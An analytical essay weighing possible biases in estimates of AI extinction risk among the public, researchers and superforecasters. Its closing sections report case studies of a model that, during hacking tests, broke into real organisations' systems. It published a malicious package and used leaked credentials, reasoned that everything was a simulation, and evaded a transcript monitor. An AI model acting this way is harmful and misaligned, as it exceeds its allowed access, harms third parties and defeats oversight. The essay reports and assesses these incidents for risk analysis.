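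Rethink Priorities reports an earlier American survey in which the median estimate for extinction from AI alone by 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent. That median is three times the one Coleman and colleagues found when they asked Americans about extinction from all causes, including AI. The two surveys used different people and wording, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But naming a cause may have raised the estimates, as it seems to have done among AI researchers.

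The claim that dread inflates the public's estimates of AI catastrophe is an inference from research on other hazards, and other influences are possible. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted how they responded to threats such as climate change and AI. Someone who expects a religious apocalypse might give a high probability of extinction without having thought much about AI.

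These findings are good reasons to give little weight to the public's percentages, whether high or low. They don't discredit what people want done about AI, because someone can object to a small risk they never agreed to take.

### AI researchers

Any bias among AI researchers could easily make their estimates too low. They may like the technology, earn their living from it, or know little about the arguments for worry. Studies have measured the first and third to some extent. Brauner and colleagues found that AI experts who saw more benefit tended slightly to see less risk, though the study's design may have produced part of this link. In Field's survey, most respondents didn't know what instrumental convergence was. This shows that they hadn't read some of the arguments for worry, but not that reading them would raise their estimates.

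The claim that pay lowers AI experts' estimates of catastrophe is only inferred from other fields, such as research on tobacco. Experts at AI companies trust companies more than academics do, but nobody has shown that their salaries lower their estimates.

A study of financial analysts by Yoav Ganzach, which Yudkowsky describes, suggests that liking something is most likely to distort a judgment of its risk when the thing is unfamiliar. When the analysts judged unfamiliar stocks, they thought the ones with high returns were also the safest. When they judged familiar stocks, they expected the riskier ones to return more, as economic theory predicts. AI researchers know today's models well, but a superhuman AI would be more like an unfamiliar stock. Yudkowsky recalls that AI once gave him "not the least anxiety", because he expected more benefit from it than from any other technology. He became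 worried only after studying it in detail.

AI experts may also judge risks outside their speciality by how vivid they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of AI risks in their own areas, and then to choose their three greatest concerns from all 24 risks. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use ranked eighth among their concerns but 20th for severity. The paper suggests that risks outside an expert's field may have seemed more salient, but the experts may also have cared about things the severity ratings left out.

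If AI researchers are inclined to see AI as safe, their typical estimate of 5 percent deserves more weight as a warning than the same figure from a campaigner. But some of the survey results suggest that many of them chose 5 percent as a convenient way to say "unlikely", in which case it would deserve less weight.

### AI safety researchers

Many safety researchers chose their field because they were already worried about AI. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 AI researchers expect a catastrophe, and that 40 of them move into safety research along with ten colleagues who don't expect one. A survey of safety researchers would then find that 80 percent expect a catastrophe, compared with 5 percent of AI researchers before the move, even though nobody had changed their mind. The survey would give the same result whether the 50 were right or wrong.

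The high level of worry among safety researchers is therefore weak evidence of danger, but their reasons for choosing the field don't show that their estimates are too high. Astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids presumably also chose their work because they thought it mattered, and that is no reason to doubt their detections.

There is direct evidence that worried people selected themselves into AI safety, at least among the leaders who met in February 2026. The idea that working on disasters every day raises their estimates is based on other professions, such as physicians, who gave higher estimates for diseases they had seen more often. But safety researchers have never seen an AI catastrophe, so the comparison is loose.

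The claim that safety researchers judge opposing arguments too harshly is also an inference. Yudkowsky describes experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disagreed with, and those who knew most about politics were especially prone to such biases. If this applies to safety researchers, it should also apply to well-read sceptics. Neither side changed its views much in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. This could be because both were biased in this way, or because both had thought the matter through beforehand.

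Safety researchers may also be overconfident. Yudkowsky admits that he once gave a 90 percent chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. By 2008 he thought this forecast was "complete gibberish", because he'd had no basis for such precision. One man's error is weak evidence about a whole field, but it is a reason to ask how safety researchers arrive at their estimates.

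### Superforecasters

Superforecasters often start with the frequency of similar past events, but there are none for human extinction. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the possible causes, says that researchers must "fumble in the dark with what we have".

Humanity has survived for about 300,000 years, but advanced AI didn't exist for any of them, so this record is no evidence that we would survive it. The record is evidence about natural disasters. If they had a 1 in 100,000 chance of wiping us out each year, our chance of lasting this long would be only about 5 percent, so the annual natural risk is probably lower than 1 in 100,000.

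Superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did, at least on the four tournament questions that have been resolved. This is the only relevant error of theirs that researchers could measure. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, most of whom were superforecasters, said they started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. This habit may make their estimates of extinction risk too low, but that is an inference.

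Yudkowsky gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates. The fund relied on a historical model that assigned a negligible probability to the market conditions of 1998, and when they occurred it lost more than $500 million in a single day. Its good results in earlier years were a poor guide to how it would do in an exceptional one. A superforecaster's record may have the same weakness, because it consists mostly of questions about ordinary events.

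The past still gives some reason for doubt. Societies have adapted to earlier inventions, and people would have been around to notice many of the failures. The record of failed doomsday predictions is weaker evidence. PauseAI concedes that everyone who has predicted the end of the world has been wrong so far, but survivors would always find this, since a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it.

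Worried experts have no better record of similar cases to rely on. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century at about one in six, but he based this on subjective judgments and meant it only as a rough guide. The lack of similar cases is therefore a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent, but not to replace it with Ord's.

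### Evidence about AI itself

We could instead look at how AI systems behave, rather than assess the people who estimate the risk. Yudkowsky wanted analyses to centre on "testable real-world assertions", and there is now more to test than in 2008. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which examines four cases where its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems.

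All four happened during tests of hacking ability, in which a model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the cases in July by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found the fourth in August, and a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

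The worst case involved a model called Claude Mythos 5. It needed an email address to open an account on PyPI, a public library of software. It first looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number so it could sign up for email, but ended up using a free email service. It then published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 systems installed. The model used login details leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database.

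The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. In July Anthropic largely accepted that explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. It withdrew this reading in September, after researchers restarted the model at various points and changed the evidence in front of it. Stronger evidence that the internet was real hardly affected what the model did, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task, and that its behaviour was reckless.

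Someone who thinks AI risk is low can find support in these cases. Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, draws the same lessons from them as from a similar breach by an OpenAI test agent, which he had called "more of a containment story than an attacker story". Anthropic agrees that its models' breaches would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and were running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. They pursued only their assigned task and didn't hide what they had done. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two later models did so about 30 percent of the time.

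A worried reader can point to other findings in the same assessment. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 could behave this badly. One of its AI monitors, which reads transcripts for dangerous behaviour, would probably have missed the case. It flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50 percent when researchers removed it. The claim that the model was in a simulation had apparently misled the monitor too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately connected it, so accidental internet access does not explain all such behaviour.

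These results count against the claim in *Irrational AI-nxiety* that AI will have whatever emotions we choose to give it, at least if the claim extends to traits such as recklessness. Anthropic didn't want a reckless model, but it had removed some training meant to teach the model to respect limits, partly because employees found the version without it more usable. It now considers this a mistake. The article was right, however, that a capable AI need not want to conquer anything, and the models did real harm just by persisting with a task.

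Bias can also affect how people report such evidence. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked whether the July announcement was a real worry or marketing, and an analyst at the firm joked that Anthropic was boasting of more break-ins than OpenAI. A wish for publicity could influence how Anthropic describes the incidents, but it can't explain why the company later disclosed its own mistakes in training and testing. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to its transcripts and staff.

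Interpreting the evidence still requires judgment, because people who accept the same facts about these incidents can disagree about how likely they were if AI turns out to be safe. Suppose two people both start with a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, and both think that, if it will, incidents like these had a 90 percent chance of happening by now. The first thinks they had a 60 percent chance of happening even if AI won't cause a catastrophe, since careless set-ups and imperfect training are common. The incidents should raise her estimate to about 7 percent. The second puts that chance at only 20 percent, so his estimate should rise to about 19 percent.

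Writing down such figures before the next incident would keep people from adjusting them to suit what happened. The participants in the adversarial collaboration did something similar when they agreed that evidence of AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would matter to both sides. The four incidents don't provide that evidence, since Anthropic found no attempt to escape oversight and no goal beyond the assigned task.
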